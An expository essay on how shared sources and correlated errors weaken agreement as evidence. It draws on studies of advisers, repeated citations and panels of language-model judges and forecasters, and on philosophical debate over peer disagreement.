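Two people may make the same mistake because they have the same information, such as outdated drawings. They may have had the same training, or use the same method, such as a faulty program. Everyone in their office may assume that another beam carries the façade, so nobody asks. Or one of them may have heard the other's answer.

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes between shared evidence, shared background and conferring. Each can make two reports match, but they have different effects on how much the match should count. In the paper's example, you think there is a 50 percent chance of a storm tomorrow, and two friends, Alex and Jessie, both tell you to expect one. Weather reports are right 80 percent of the time, and the figures imply that each friend also passes on a report correctly 80 percent of the time. Hearing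 from Alex should raise your confidence to 68 percent. Hearing from Jessie as well should raise it to 82 percent if she read a different report, but only to 76 percent if she read the same one.

Jessie adds something even in the second case, because Alex might have misremembered the report. But however many friends repeat that report, your confidence can never pass 80 percent, because they can only convince you of what was in it. Pilditch and colleagues cite experiments in which people failed to see that sources who share evidence are partly redundant. People seemed better at allowing for a shared background.

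### How often both miss the same error

False agreement occurs when the agent and the peer both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) show in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that its frequency depends only on how often each errs and how strongly their errors are correlated.

Take a large set of false claims, such as totals that each leave out a load. Let $E_1$ be 1 when the agent wrongly accepts a claim and 0 when she rejects it, and let $E_2$ do the same for the peer. They accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the claims. The covariance of $E_1$ and $E_2$ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Their product is 1 only when both err, so

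$$\text{Cov}(E_1, E_2) = P(\text{both err}) - p_1 p_2$$

The error correlation, $r$, is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{both err}) = p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If the engineer and her colleague each wrongly accept 20 percent of false claims, the formula becomes $0.04 + 0.16r$. Her colleague exposes one of her errors whenever he rejects a false claim that she accepted.

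| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Share of the agent's errors that the peer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 15.2% | 24% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The colleague is equally accurate in every row, so someone who knew only his error rate could not tell whether he would catch most of her errors or none. Correlations well above zero do occur. Gorbett and colleagues measured one of about 0.25 between the answers of paired language models.

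An average such as 48 percent can also hide which errors get through. Suppose 91 out of 1,000 false claims depend on a load missing from the handbook, and both engineers always accept those. Each also accepts 109 of the other 909 through unrelated slips, and both engineers make about 13 of these errors. They then share 104 errors, the 10.4 percent in the table. He exposes 96 of her 109 slips, or 88 percent, but none of her 91 handbook errors.

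Shared flaws weaken his approval as evidence more than they weaken his objections. Suppose he objects to 5 percent of right calculations. If their errors are unrelated, his approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.21, as in the earlier example of a careful recalculation. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the ratio is 0.52/0.95, or 0.55, so his approval is much weaker evidence that she is right. His objection has a ratio of 16 with unrelated errors and 9.6 with correlated ones, so she should take it seriously in both cases.

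Two people can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes, so their rate of false agreement can't exceed the lower of their error rates. If one accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other 5 percent, both accept 0.5 percent when their errors are unrelated and at most 5 percent. At that maximum, the correlation between their errors is only 0.69. When error rates differ, a correlation well below 1 can therefore mean that the less accurate person makes every mistake the other makes.

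The engineer might look for someone with a different background, but that person could be less accurate, which would offset the gain in independence. If she replaces her colleague with an outsider whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with hers, but who accepts 30 percent of false claims, the share of false claims that both accept falls only from 10.4 percent to 9.7 percent. The outsider exposes 52 percent of her errors, compared with 48 percent for her colleague.

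### Confidence from opinions that are bound to agree

People seem to find agreement reassuring even when they know it was guaranteed. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009), people estimated the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt and rated their confidence. They then saw three other people's estimates, could revise their own, rated their confidence again and chose whether to bet on their answer. Accurate answers earned a bonus.

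The Overcoming Bias blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence* quotes the instructions. On half the trials, participants read that the researchers had drawn the three estimates at random from 100 made by earlier participants. On the other half, they read that the three came from those closest to their own first estimate.

Other people's estimates are nearly worthless as a check if someone sees only those closest to her own. If she guesses 200 calories for a food that has 300, a few of 100 other people will probably have guessed about 200 too, and she will see those. She would have found similar support for an accurate guess.

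Yet only the selected estimates raised people's confidence. People bet on 58 percent of their answers after seeing selected estimates and 42 percent after seeing random ones, though they knew on each trial how the researchers had chosen the estimates. They were more accurate with the random estimates, according to the researchers' 2008 conference summary. Random estimates often conflict with one another and with the person's own, which is uncomfortable but indicates how uncertain the answer is.

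The selected estimates agreed with one another and were also close to the person's own answer, so either feature could have raised confidence. Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, added a condition in which the advisers' estimates agreed but were far from the person's first estimate. They confirmed that accuracy depended on whether the opinions were independent, but found that confidence came mostly from closeness to the person's own estimate. *A consistency account of advice taking* (2020) argues that agreement among advisers and closeness both matter. Closeness is the greater worry for the engineer, because a colleague who uses the same handbook will produce a figure close to hers.

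Hugo Mercier suggested in an online exchange that egocentric discounting could be useful when everyone else got their views from one source, because it would then be sensible to treat those views as a single opinion. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel replied that their results suggested the opposite, since correlated opinions influenced people more than independent ones did.

### One source cited many times

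A second kind of empty agreement arises when many people repeat one source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) cite a finding that more than 80 percent of blogs denying climate change relied on one self-described polar bear expert who had done no relevant research. They ran five experiments to test whether readers take such shared sourcing into account, each with 240 people in three equal groups.

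In the first, people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four articles that said it would, each citing a different expert, and one that said it wouldn't. A second group read the same five articles, except that the four favourable ones all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve.

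The table shows how much higher the average rating was in the first two groups than in the third.

| What people read | Four experts or witnesses | One, cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| Japan articles, naming the sources before giving a rating | 14 | 11 |
| Japan articles, only people who had said that several sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
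| News articles on a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

The bear experiment was the only one in which four sources persuaded people significantly more than one source cited four times. People had noticed the repetition, since they could identify the sources' names afterwards at well above chance.

Readers in the first experiment might have assumed that four journalists had each vetted the expert. The student essays were meant to rule this out, because students could hardly verify claims about tax, and all the favourable essays contained the same six facts. Readers still gave 11 more points to a source cited by four students than to a source cited by one.

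The fourth row is less clear. Before reading, half the participants said that articles with different sources were more believable than articles sharing one. Among them, the gap between the two kinds of agreement was 6 points, but that comparison included only 79 people, too few to show that the true gap is zero. In a further analysis of the third experiment, which left out the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings, people did partly discount the single source. A repeat of the experiment gave the same result.

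Nearly everyone can see that if one pupil saw a bear and three others repeated the story, there is still only one witness. Yousif and colleagues suggest that people are worse at recognizing when reports share a single source if nobody can directly observe the answer, as with an economic forecast.

Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes offered another explanation in 2022. Readers may have doubted that the four economists were independent, because economists often use the same data. When the researchers stressed that the sources were independent, people gave them more weight. This could explain why four economists persuaded readers little more than one did, but not why one economist became more persuasive when four articles cited him.

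In *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024) showed fictional social media posts about 60 claims to 75 people. Four users cited either four different studies or the same one. On average, independent studies moved people's beliefs only 2 points more than a shared study did. But 22 percent of people were clearly more persuaded by independent studies, by a median of 9 points, and 8 percent were more persuaded by the shared one, also by a median of 9 points. Most people showed no detectable preference. The effect of independence was no larger for claims that someone could check, which counts against the explanation that Yousif and colleagues gave for the bear.

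The illusion may also fade with repetition. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues), people read one post on each side of the debate over genetically modified crops, then up to ten posts supporting the crops. After four supporting posts, confidence was similar whether the posts cited one expert or several. By the tenth, it had levelled off among people who kept reading about the same expert but had kept rising among those who read about different ones. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, gave the same pattern. Both experiments used a single topic on which few people have strong views. An engineer who asks two or three colleagues won't hear enough repetition for the illusion to fade.

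### Whether a dependent opinion adds evidence

Readers are sometimes right to give some weight to repeated opinions, but philosophers disagree about when. By Goldman's test, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to follow the first when the first is right. Adam Elga says that another opinion should move us only as far as it is independent of those already counted, and calls this "completely uncontroversial". Thomas Kelly, who opposes Elga in the wider debate about disagreement, agrees that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Independence in this sense is about how the opinions arose, whereas the Independence principle is about how an agent may judge someone who disagrees with her.

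Jennifer Lackey rejected this consensus in 2013. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains Lackey's argument using a case of cheating in a logic exam. Three classmates, all good at logic, sit near you. Anna has answered that a claim is false, while Beth and Chad have answered that it is true. You then remember seeing Chad copy from Beth, so the two-to-one majority no longer seems to favour "true".

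Lackey asks how Chad copied Beth's answer. He may have checked her reasoning, or at least considered whether she was reliable, and either way his agreement adds evidence beyond Beth's answer alone. Lackey calls this kind of copying autonomous dependence. If Chad would have copied anything Beth wrote, his agreement adds no evidence, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality. Someone who forms beliefs that way isn't Beth's epistemic peer, so we don't need a special rule about dependent opinions to dismiss him. Lackey also denies that an opinion carries more weight the more independent it is.

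Barnett replies that this works only if peers must be equally rational. Elga's definition requires only that they be equally accurate. By that definition, if Chad blindly copies Beth, he is her peer, because he is right exactly when she is. His opinion still adds nothing, and that can only be because it depends on hers.

His other example involves no irrational copying. Dawn judges the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of other people judge it from their strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. You should still think the chicken is equally likely to be either, since one method has failed and you have no idea which. The millions' shared verdict counts as one opinion, even though they may never have met and each may have discovered the method alone.

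Barnett concludes that the value of agreement as evidence depends on whether you could have predicted it. If knowing how both people form their beliefs would let you be certain in advance that one person's belief would match the other's, then that belief depends completely on the other and adds no evidence.

Numbers make the cases easier to compare. Suppose that Beth is right five times in six, that Chad never changes a right answer, and that you started with no view. Beth's answer alone should make you 83 percent confident. If Chad copies it blindly, you should stay at 83. If he checks it and has a 50 percent chance of catching a mistake, his agreement should raise you to 91 percent:

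$$\frac{5/6}{5/6 + (1/6 \times 1/2)} = \frac{10}{11}$$

If Chad worked alone and is as reliable as Beth, and their errors are unrelated, his agreement should raise your confidence to 96 percent. So Lackey is right that a copied answer can provide evidence, and Barnett agrees. On Barnett's account, it does so because Chad might have found a mistake.

In Lackey's harder case, Chad copies from Beth after considering only whether she is reliable. His copying is some evidence because it shows that he trusts her, but it adds nothing if you already knew that. His good opinion of Beth would have counted just as much if he had missed the exam.

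Unpredictability alone isn't enough, however. Suppose Chad rolls a die, writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he gets a six, and copies her answer otherwise. You can't predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not, but if you already know Beth's answer, you learn only how the die fell from his. Barnett treats this as a mixture of two defects, dependence and irrelevant noise. Goldman's test handles it more simply. Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

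Coady objects that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. But on the cases in the exam room, Goldman's test and Barnett's account give the same verdicts, and Lackey's examples of useful copying pass both. Lackey still disputes that more independence always means more evidence, and Pilditch and colleagues describe a result by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann that gives her some support. When the quality of measuring devices is uncertain, two matching readings from one device can sometimes be better evidence than matching readings from two, because they suggest that the device isn't producing random noise. But matching readings from one device don't rule out a fault that affects every reading in the same way, which is the kind of fault the handbook has.

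The engineer and her colleague are like the people who judge chickens by their strut. He never saw her sheet, but anyone who knew what the handbook left out could have predicted his 460. She doesn't know about the omission, and on Barnett's account, whether two opinions are dependent is relative to what the person weighing them knows. So she could be entirely reasonable to treat his figure as a second opinion and still be misled by it.

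Allowing for a shared source is harder still when opinions reach the engineer through someone else. Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, who talks to Alex and Jessie and then tells you that a storm is coming. You would want to trust him less if Alex and Jessie had read the same report. Bayesian networks, diagrams that researchers use to calculate how pieces of evidence combine, gave the right answer for Alex and Jessie alone. With Danny in between, you have to decide how much he allowed for the shared report before you can calculate anything. If a manager tells the engineer that two colleagues have approved her beam, she should ask him where each got the list of loads.

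## How to test whether peers make the same errors

The engineer can ask her colleagues which handbook they use, but she can't ask about an assumption that none of them has noticed making. If she has their past answers, she can look for shared errors without knowing what caused them. She needs questions whose correct answers were established independently of her colleagues' opinions, and a record of who got each one wrong.

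### From a record of errors to a number of opinions

Suppose the firm has 200 old load calculations, and site measurements show the true load for each. The engineer and her colleague redo all 200 separately. Each gets 40 wrong, and 20 of those are the same. If their errors were unrelated, only about 8 would coincide, because he would miss a fifth of the 40 that she missed. The error correlation is the excess overlap divided by the two standard deviations, as in the formula for false agreement:

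$$r = \frac{0.10 - 0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.375$$

She can then convert $r$ into an effective number of independent opinions. For $k$ people whose errors have an average correlation of $r$, it is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

For the two engineers this is 2/1.375, or 1.45, so her colleague adds less than half of an independent opinion.

The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. If $k$ estimates each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, their average has variance $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)r)/k$. The average of $n$ unrelated estimates has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and the two variances are equal when $n = k_{\text{eff}}$. The formula is only a guide for votes.

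| Error correlation | 2 people | 5 people | 9 people | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.43 | 1.92 | 2.14 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

However many people she asks, the effective number never exceeds $1/r$.

The test can miss a shared flaw. If none of the 200 old buildings had cladding, for example, she can't learn from the record that both engineers leave it out. When the answers are numbers, the test also misses a constant error, because correlation measures only whether errors rise and fall together. If both engineers were always about 40 kilonewtons too low, with unrelated scatter around that, the correlation would be 0 and the formula would count their answers as two full opinions, but their average would still be about 40 too low. So she should also check the average error.

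Errors may also overlap more on wrong calculations than on right ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which analyses votes from 28 language models, allows for this by treating good and bad cases separately. If the engineer mainly wants to know how far she can rely on her colleague's approval, she should compute the error correlation using only the wrong calculations.

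She also needs a lot of questions. If each engineer got 6 of 30 old calculations wrong, and 3 of those errors were shared, the correlation would again be 0.375. But one fewer shared error would lower it to 0.17, and one more would raise it to 0.58. Two colleagues rarely answer hundreds of the same settled questions, but AI models routinely do, so they are the best-measured case.

### Nine models worth two votes

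Developers often have a panel of language models grade other models' work, in the hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had given.

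The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their majority verdict was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best model alone. In Kohli's simulation, nine models with the same individual error patterns but independent errors would have reached about 94 percent. On three other sets of questions, the best model was 2.5 to 6.5 points more accurate than the panel.

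Agreement among the models was still informative. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent for the majority answer when at least one dissented. But unanimous answers were wrong about nine times in 100, whereas they would have been wrong about twice in 10,000 if the models' errors had been independent.

Models may make the same errors because some questions are hard for everyone. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, and 36 of those were in the third of questions on which people disagreed most, so some of the "errors" are debatable. To test how much of the correlation came from difficulty, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions on which people disagreed about equally. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so difficulty of this kind accounts for only a small part of it.

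Adding more models would hardly have helped, because five were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average, and at this correlation no number of models could exceed 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

On the three sets of sentence questions, Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for panels of people and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison probably favours people, because it draws ten answers at random from the pool of 100 for each question instead of following the same individuals across questions. The pool also supplied the answer key, so a mistake that most people made would count as the right answer.

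The formula fits numerical estimates better than votes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Errors in repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 such answers were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones.

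An average correlation can't show how often a whole panel fails at once. Suppose three checkers each accept 200 of 1,000 false claims, and any two of them share 104 of these errors. Each pair's errors then have a correlation of 0.4, and the effective number of independent checkers is 1.67. But all three may share as few as 8 errors or as many as 104.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general and counts how often 67 recent models from 21 providers all fail on the same problem. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while estimates based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.1 to 2.3 percent. Seventeen is a small count, but the same gap appeared on harder mathematics and on programming problems.

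Multiple-choice questions can hide shared errors too. On 79 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options and the models had to write their own answers, every model failed the same 10. With only a few options, some model in a large group will probably pick the right one by luck. The engineer's question has no list of options, so a test of her colleagues should not have one either.

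### Which models err together

A correlation of this kind counts two wrong answers as a shared error even if they differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses two public collections of multiple-choice results, covering more than 350 models. In one, with 71 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

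Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 points in the larger collection and 2 in the smaller. A shared architecture added about 8 points in the larger collection. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

However, random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may tend to choose wrong answers that are nearly right. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from something the models share. Either way, using one model to check another fails when both choose the same wrong answer.

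The study also graded models using another model's answers as the key. Grades were too high for models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct, and too low for more accurate models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

Whether two models come from the same company is a poor guide to whether they will make the same errors. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. The least correlated pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, also came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.16.

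The correlation between errors is higher in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters, though Spiro gives about 1.3.

Part of this correlation comes from how error is measured. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters both put 60 percent on an event that doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.6, even if neither reasoned badly. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but those figures come from earlier research, so the gap may be smaller on the same questions.

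The study also tested whether the models' bias passes to people who can consult them, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those the models would have given, but they also moved towards the truth. After accounting for that, the study detected no separate influence from the models (p = 0.36). This is only weak evidence that the models had no influence, because the test had just a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models.

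The bias may have passed from people to models, which learned from what people wrote. Before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models tended to overestimate the same kinds of event, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Five topics are too few to establish this explanation, and the correlation disappeared in later questions, possibly by chance. If the explanation is right, a person who asks a model to check a forecast may be asking a peer with much the same biases.

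### A test that needs no answers

Often nobody has a set of questions with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose instead asking both reasoners about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one of these is true, so if both reasoners accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. An observer can tell this without knowing which claim is false. The share of pairs of claims on which this happens is therefore a minimum for the reasoners' rate of false agreement.

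In the paper's example, two reasoners judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, and the test counts those errors. In the other 4, both reject the true claim. Two reasoners who were right would also accept one claim and reject the other, so no analysis of the verdicts alone can distinguish these 4 errors from correct agreement.

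The engineer made this kind of error. If someone asks her and her colleague whether the beam carries the cladding, and separately whether it carries no cladding, both will say no to the first question and yes to the second. Their answers are consistent, so the test does not detect the error.

The test therefore works best on careless reasoners. Gorbett and colleagues tried it on yes-or-no answers from 15 open models. It caught 71 to 98 percent of their false agreements, depending on the set of questions, but largely because many of the models tended to answer yes to everything. When the results were corrected for that tendency, the range fell to 30 to 78 percent. A high count is a clear warning, but a count of zero offers little reassurance, especially when two people take care not to contradict themselves.

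The same study also used known answers to test whether pairing models from different families helps. It used probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the mean error correlation was 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for different-family pairs, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

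A lower correlation made so little difference because about half of the false agreement would have occurred by chance. If two reasoners each accept 20 percent of false claims, lowering their correlation by 0.1 reduces false agreement by only 1.6 percentage points. False agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs of models, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families. Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring both accuracy and shared error on material like what the models will check.

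When two reasoners agree and nobody can check every claim, it is useful to look at the claims on which either one hesitated. With one type of probe, about 10 percent of the claims that both probes accepted were false. Among the tenth of those claims that the less certain probe came closest to rejecting, 23 percent were false. This method won't find errors that both reasoners make confidently, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports that confident errors recur across providers more often than chance would predict.

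### What reduces shared errors

If the engineer finds that she and her colleague share many errors, she can look for a more accurate checker. Suppose each accepts 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, so that both accept the same 10.4 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would reduce that share to 7.2 percent. Replacing him with a colleague who accepts only 5 percent of false claims would reduce it to 4.5 percent, even with the correlation still at 0.4. But she has to know that the new colleague is accurate on questions like hers, because someone who rarely makes mistakes may still have learned from the same handbook and share its errors.

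*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows why accuracy can matter more than the number of peers. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time, but the vote often failed to select it because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Chen also found that votes among three models of unequal quality usually did worse than the best of the three. Among models of similar quality, a mixed group did about 3 points better than repeated answers from the best model.

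A less accurate peer can still be worth consulting if their errors differ from those of other peers. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Grok 4 was the third most accurate forecaster but the hardest to replace in the best combination, because its errors had little in common with the others'. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) trained a program to combine forecasts from 15 models. The weight it gave each model depended more on how independent that model's errors were than on how accurate it was.

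The practical gain in Douven's experiment was small, however. On questions that the models couldn't have seen in training, the combined forecast had a mean squared error of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a plain average. A forecaster who answered 50 percent every time would score 0.25. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from making the forecasts less confident rather than from using the models' differences.

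Peers that use different methods may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models, which reason before they give a verdict, with "decision models", which only return probabilities for a fixed list of answers. On the 84 most confident errors that one decision model, Jev, made on rating scales, three language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with an expected 50.3 percent if their errors had been independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent.

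The answers counted as right here were human ratings of items such as essays and chatbot replies. The raters had disagreed with each other about most of Jev's confident errors that had several ratings, and they may have followed conventions that nobody gave the models. The second decision model is also an adapted language model, so its method may differ less than its output suggests. A new method helps only if it differs at the point where the error arises. If the engineer enters the same list of loads into another firm's software, it will also give 460 kilonewtons.

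New data can supply what the list leaves out. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that giving each AI forecaster a different part of the evidence prevents herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence. It also reports that discussion made groups of different models more accurate but not groups of copies of one model. The engineer could give one colleague the structural drawings and another the façade supplier's delivery schedule. The second colleague would see from the schedule that tonnes of cladding were due at the site and would have to ask which beam would carry it.

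Direct measurement depends least on what anyone believes, but the engineer has to measure the right thing. If she weighs only the items on her list, she will miss the cladding. A load cell, a device that measures force, would register the cladding if placed under the end of the beam, even if nobody had thought of it, but by then the steel would be in place. Before ordering the steel, she could take the same measurement in a finished building of similar design and compare the result with the handbook's prediction for that building.

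## Whether disagreement should lower confidence

Suppose the engineer has checked her colleague's reliability as well as she can. He has no stake in the answer, his record is as good as hers, and they seldom make the same errors. They have worked from the same drawings, but she gets 460 kilonewtons for the beam and he gets 510. Until they find out why their figures differ, she has to decide how confident to be in her own. Philosophers have argued about such cases for some twenty years, usually with simpler examples.

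### The restaurant case

The standard example is Christensen's restaurant bill, which you and a friend split equally in your heads. You get $43 each, and your friend gets $45. If the bill is $71.20 and you add a 20 percent tip, half of the bill is $35.60, the tip on that half is $7.12, and each share is $42.72, or $43 to the nearest dollar. When you disagreed in the past, a calculator showed that each of you was right equally often, and tonight neither of you is more tired or has drunk more wine.

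Even most opponents of conciliationism accept that, although your sum was right, you should now be much less confident in $43, and not much more confident in it than in $45. Conciliationists think that learning of a disagreement with an epistemic peer should generally move you substantially towards the peer's view. The best-known version is the equal weight view, which Elga (2007) defends in *Reflection and Disagreement*. He asks you to set aside your reasoning about the disputed question and consider how likely you would be to be right if the two of you disagreed in circumstances like these. If the answer is 50 percent, you should be 50 percent confident that you are right once you do disagree.

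Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, adapts an example to show why actual disagreement matters. Two copy-editors count the mistakes in many articles. They agree on the right count for 80 percent of the articles, agree on a wrong count for 10 percent, and disagree about the remaining 10 percent, where each is right half the time. Before they compare counts for an article, each has an 85 percent chance of being right. If they then find that they disagree, the chance falls to 50 percent. The possibility of disagreement was there all along, so it gives neither a reason to change their confidence.

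Giving a peer's opinion the same weight as your own doesn't always mean averaging the two. If you are 92 percent confident of something and learn that a peer has independently become 91 percent confident, Christensen thinks you should become more confident, since the peer's opinion suggests that you didn't make a mistake.

The main premise of conciliationism is a rule that Christensen calls Independence. Under this rule, you can't use the reasoning behind your own answer to judge how far to trust your friend's. You may consider your friend's record, or how much wine each of you has drunk, but not your own calculation. The rule stops you from concluding that your friend must be wrong because they disagree with you, an argument anyone could use to dismiss any critic. That argument assumes your calculation was sound, which the disagreement has put in doubt.

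Arithmetic shows especially clearly why you must set your own reasoning aside, at least partly, to take seriously the possibility that you made a mistake. Given a bill of $71.20, the share must be $43. If you relied fully on that calculation while considering your friend's answer, no amount of disagreement could lower your confidence. Christensen points out that you would have to set the calculation aside even if you were dining alone and felt dizzy.

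He admits that it is hard to say how much to set aside, but tentatively suggests setting aside only the disputed steps. If your friend agrees that the share before rounding is $42.72 but still insists on $45, you can use the agreed $42.72 to judge the answer. Similarly, when the engineer and her colleague compare their loads line by line, they can use every line they agree on to assess the others.

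Elga argues that any alternative to giving a peer's view equal weight leads to absurdity. Suppose that whenever you and a peer disagree, you may be 70 percent confident that your peer made the mistake. After 100 disagreements, you could conclude without checking a single answer that your peer made about 70 of the mistakes and you made about 30, so you are the better judge. Philosophers call such reasoning bootstrapping.

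### The case for standing firm

The philosopher Weatherson explains why it seems odd to move towards a friend's different conclusion merely because your friend accepts the reasons for it. You have already looked at those reasons and found them unconvincing, or you would have reached that conclusion yourself.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, turns this complaint into an argument. Two people have the same evidence about a hypothesis, and it makes the hypothesis unlikely. One judges the evidence correctly and has a credence of 0.2, while the other overrates it and has a credence of 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5. They have to move by the same amount even though only one of them reasoned badly, and what the evidence supported makes no difference to where they finish. The result is worse if both reason badly. If the evidence supports 0.3 and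 they begin at 0.7 and 0.9, they meet at 0.8, which is then the reasonable credence for them to have on the equal weight view as Kelly understands it.

Kelly also asks why opinions should outweigh all other evidence. A forecaster's belief that it will rain is evidence of rain because it is a reliable sign of rain, just as red litmus paper is a reliable sign of acid. If a peer's belief is one sign among many, it should count alongside the others and not replace them.

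On a fully steadfast view, which Elga calls the right-reasons view, whoever reasoned correctly may ignore the disagreement. Kelly thinks this goes too far. Suppose a mathematician has found a correct proof of a famous conjecture, and she shows it to many respected colleagues, making sure they don't influence each other. They all wrongly declare it unsound. Even though she is right, it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain. She should also become a little less certain after the first objection, because if each objection left her confidence unchanged, all of them together would too.

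Kelly therefore defends the total evidence view, on which the reasonable credence depends both on the original evidence and on what peers make of it. The person who correctly arrived at 0.2 should move up, but not as far as 0.5. Neither kind of evidence always dominates. One dissenter may count for little against a proof, while many independent dissenters can outweigh almost anything. Kelly can also answer Elga's charge of bootstrapping, because he thinks people may favour themselves over a peer only where their evidence supports it. Elga would reply that even someone who has judged far better than a friend gets no evidence of this by comparing their answers.

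Christensen agrees that discarding the original evidence would be a serious fault, but denies that conciliationists do so. Responding correctly to a disagreement means taking proper account of one piece of evidence, and it can't repair every earlier mistake. Someone who lowers their confidence from 0.8 to 0.5 has responded properly to the peer's opinion but still has a level of confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

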